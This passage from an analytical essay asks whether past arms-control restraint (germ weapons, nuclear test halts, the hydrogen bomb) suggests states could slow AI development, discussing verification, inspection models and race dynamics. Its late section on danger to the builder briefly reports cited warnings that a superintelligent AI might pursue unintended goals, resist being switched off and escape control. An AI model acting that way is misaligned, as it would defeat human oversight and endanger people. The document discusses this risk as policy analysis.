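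None of the weapons that states gave up had civilian value comparable to AI's. The closest case is encryption, which much of the economy came to need despite American export controls. AI's civilian value also counts against restraint, because a government that slows frontier models slows them for hospitals as well as armies. Nixon, by contrast, could end the germ weapons programme and keep vaccine research.

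Ownership also differs, because Nixon and de Klerk could order state programmes to stop, whereas a government that wanted to slow AI would have to regulate companies that can lobby, sue or move some of their work abroad. Encryption is again the closest case. This difference again makes restraint harder, and it may also make restraint harder to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go as a sign of American state power. If the American government announced a slowdown, Chinese officials might suspect it of letting companies continue in secret, much as General Smirnov probably suspected after Nixon's announcement.

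### Timing and speed

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly finished modernising the nuclear weapons they withdrew. AI is still improving quickly, so it looks more like the hydrogen bomb in 1950 or multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, two cases in which the United States refused to hold back.

Rivals can also catch up faster in AI. The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb three years after the United States and deployed multiple-warhead missiles about five years after, while estimates put the American lead in AI at months. Herbert York argued for waiting to build the hydrogen bomb partly because it takes a country years to build a large stock. A company can copy a finished AI model at once, and only its supply of chips limits how many copies it can run. York's argument is therefore weaker for AI, although the American lead in compute may provide some of the protection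 that a large stock of atomic bombs provided in 1950.

### How inspection can expose a state to attack

A rival that cannot check a state's restraint has little reason to believe in it. Inspections would let the rival check, but states often refuse them even when they have nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that they refuse because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns where its defences are weak.

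In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. An agreement requires what they call transparency, meaning that the watching state has a good enough chance of detecting secret work. It also requires what they call security, meaning that the watching state doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

If we ignore the lower value of later gains, the transparency requirement is:

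(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λW − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. W is what the cheating state gains from having the weapon, compared with its position if the other side punishes it, and k is the cost of the work. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both states an arms race, and it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward and later withdraw. Cheating brings no net gain if the expected loss on the left is at least as large as the expected gain on the right.

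Suppose S is 10, W is 50, k is 1, and secret work has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. The watching state then needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 59 per cent. Suppose also that any inspections good enough to detect more than half of secret work would reveal too much about the inspected state's defences. An agreement is then possible in the first case but not in the second, although both states would be better off with one.

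Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several arms races. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses.

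Inspection is less dangerous where civilian firms run the sites, the press is free and few other secrets are nearby. By that standard, the United States could open its AI data centres to inspectors more safely than China could. But Coe and Vaynman also expect more intrusive inspections where a state can arm quickly and where a weapon resembles something civilian, and both conditions apply to AI.

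### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how two features of a technology affect inspections. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. When the technology is widely used, a close look reveals many unrelated military and commercial secrets. In what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, both are true, and a state may find no inspection that is thorough enough to be useful and limited enough to be safe.

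"Dual Use Deception" tests, on 24 weapons technologies, the idea that arms control is hardest when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart. A uranium enrichment plant can supply power stations or bombs, but nuclear sites are few and isolated, so states have accepted inspectors. Ships are everywhere, but a battleship does not look like a cargo vessel, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could rely on intelligence. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970 have both problems, which puts them in what the paper calls the "dead zone". Biological weapons are the only kind in that group that states have agreed to ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

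Spacecraft show how a technology can enter the dead zone. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what most Soviet ones were for. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s armed forces and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

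Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and suggest that governments limit what states do with it instead of what they possess. The American anti-satellite pledge of 2022 does this by ruling out destructive missile tests, which are visible, without restricting possession of the missiles.

Their evidence concerns negotiated agreements, however, and a state can carry out its own decision without foreign inspectors. Biotechnology was already in the dead zone when Nixon gave up biological weapons, and the United States has kept to his decision. Poor verification still makes a rival less likely to believe in restraint and follow it, and makes cheating harder to notice.

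### What a rival could see of an AI slowdown

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together in a building that needs a great deal of power and cooling. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore places AI somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can count, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons. The same chips may serve researchers, paying customers and intelligence agencies, so records of their use could reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its compute in a crisis.

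Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict what inspectors see, opponents of an agreement point to the remaining uncertainty, and their demands for more access increase the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse, because analysts can use it to extract more secrets from the same records. A similar dispute arose over nuclear testing in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They avoided the dispute that summer only by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

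Hatz cites a more hopeful view from Mauricio Baker, who argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if governments focused on chips. But counting chips would reveal little about compliance with a rule like Amodei's waiting period, which limits how companies use their newest models internally. Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is running a model for customers or using it to design the next one.

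### Slowing as against giving up

An AI slowdown most resembles a halt to nuclear testing, in which a state gives up mainly new designs. A state that slowed AI would likewise keep its existing models, so it would give up much less than AI's full military and economic value. This favours restraint, and it weakens the comparison with the hydrogen bomb, which Truman's advisers did not want him to build at all. But a slowdown, like any moratorium, is easy to reverse and therefore hard to trust. A leader that slows AI alone also uses up its advantage, whereas a shared test halt favours the leader.

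Patell and Guest consider a different kind of restraint, in which the United States builds very powerful AI but promises not to use it to threaten other states' survival. The closest precedent is Nixon's promise not to use chemical weapons first, which left the American stockpile in place. Patell and Guest think rivals might doubt such a promise, mainly because AI might make the United States so powerful that penalties which seem large today would no longer restrain it, and because its leaders or their aims might change. They think the promise could still reassure a rival that was unsure whether AI could bring that much power. It would not reduce the danger of losing control of the AI itself.

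### The case that the precedents fail

States have mostly given up weapons that added little to their security, often after development had levelled off. AI is valuable, still improving and hard to check, and it earns money. The hydrogen bomb is therefore the closest precedent.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, supports this view with a comparison first posted in December 2025. It sets AI beside chemical and biological weapons and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions:

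- strategic value
- how far military and economic motives coincide
- how separable civilian and military uses are
- verification
- effects on reputation
- available substitutes
- barriers to entry
- the time available to reach an agreement

Dasdan judges AI the hardest of the technologies to control on most points of comparison. For example, countries gain prestige from leading in AI, whereas germ weapons bring them shame. Governments took 78 years from the first large gas attacks of 1915 to agree on a full ban on chemical weapons, and they may have far less time to agree on AI. Dasdan considers the overlap between AI's economic and military uses the most important barrier, because a country could not restrict one without restricting the other.

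These ratings are one person's judgement, as Dasdan says. The comparison is good evidence that AI would be harder to control than the weapons it covers, but it covers only weapons on which states reached agreements, so it cannot show how closely AI resembles the cases in which restraint failed. It also measures how hard coordination between states would be, which matters less to a state that would gain by holding back alone.

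Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but they see room for limits on specific uses. They also find that control is easier when fewer countries have to agree. That makes AI easier to control for now, since the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate how often states leave promising technologies unbuilt. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet computer network. He also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. One of his examples is an AI case from the early 1990s, when the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

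Maas argues that an unbuilt technology leaves few records, and that people later assume it would never have worked. This is a good reason not to treat the hydrogen bomb as typical. But his list of abandoned projects, like a list of renunciations, is incomplete, so it cannot show how often states hold back. Maas himself is only slightly more optimistic because of it. He notes that AI has fewer of the features that helped states stop on their own, such as a long wait for any profitable use, a single institution in charge and public aversion.

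### Danger to the builder

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that a state might lose control of its own AI. In the inequality set out earlier, R is the danger a state avoids by restraining itself. If R is large enough, restraint benefits the state even when it has no effect on the rival.

Earlier technologies also endangered the states that held them. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. Governments regulate their own nuclear reactors without waiting for rivals to do the same, because an accident would hurt their own people. Hatz finds that research on applying such safety rules to AI is fairly optimistic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that an AI far more capable than people might do much worse harm than a local accident. It might pursue goals that its builders never intended, resist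 attempts to switch it off and endanger human survival.

The reply depends on how likely such a catastrophe is. Suppose a state would lose 100 units in the catastrophe and 6 units of security by slowing down. Unless slowing down brings other gains, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than six percentage points. Researchers disagree widely about the danger. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe.

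### When a rival's system could do the same harm

American restraint on biological weapons could not prevent an anthrax leak in the Soviet Union, but such a leak hardly threatened Americans. An AI that escaped control in China could harm the United States as much as one that escaped in California. So the worse a runaway system would be for the whole world, the less a state can protect itself by stopping only its own work.

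Let x be the chance that the state's own AI causes a catastrophe and y the chance that its rival's does. If the two chances are independent and stopping has no effect on the rival, a state that stops lowers the total risk by:

x(1 − y)

If a state's own programme carries a 20 per cent risk and its rival's carries 10 per cent, stopping lowers the total risk by 18 percentage points. If the rival's risk is 90 per cent, stopping lowers the total by only two points. If slowing also gives the rival an opening, the rival's risk rises and the total can go up, as it did under some of the rules Gan tested.

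The reply is therefore most convincing for accidents that mainly hurt the country where they happen, since a state can avoid those whatever its rival does. For a global catastrophe, much depends on how the least cautious developer behaves. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race for this reason, so that it would have a lead it could use for safety. Rendall and colleagues object to his assumptions that China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms afterwards, and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

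They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may start if it believes the United States is racing. If they are right, y is lower than supporters of a race assume, and restraint is more valuable.

A rival could also be more willing to follow another state's restraint if winning the race would endanger the winner. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, so a convincing first step by one can persuade the other to hold back too. Dasdan cites researchers who think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and a RAND model in which the type of dilemma depends on the assumed benefits and drawbacks. A trust dilemma becomes more likely the more both governments fear losing control of AI, but a government that believes it can control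 its own AI may still prefer to race.

A country could also reduce the danger from its rival's AI by sharing safety research, which would not require the rival to slow down. Rendall and colleagues think this might work even if other proposals fail. The nuclear precedents are mixed. Jeffrey Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, he found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.
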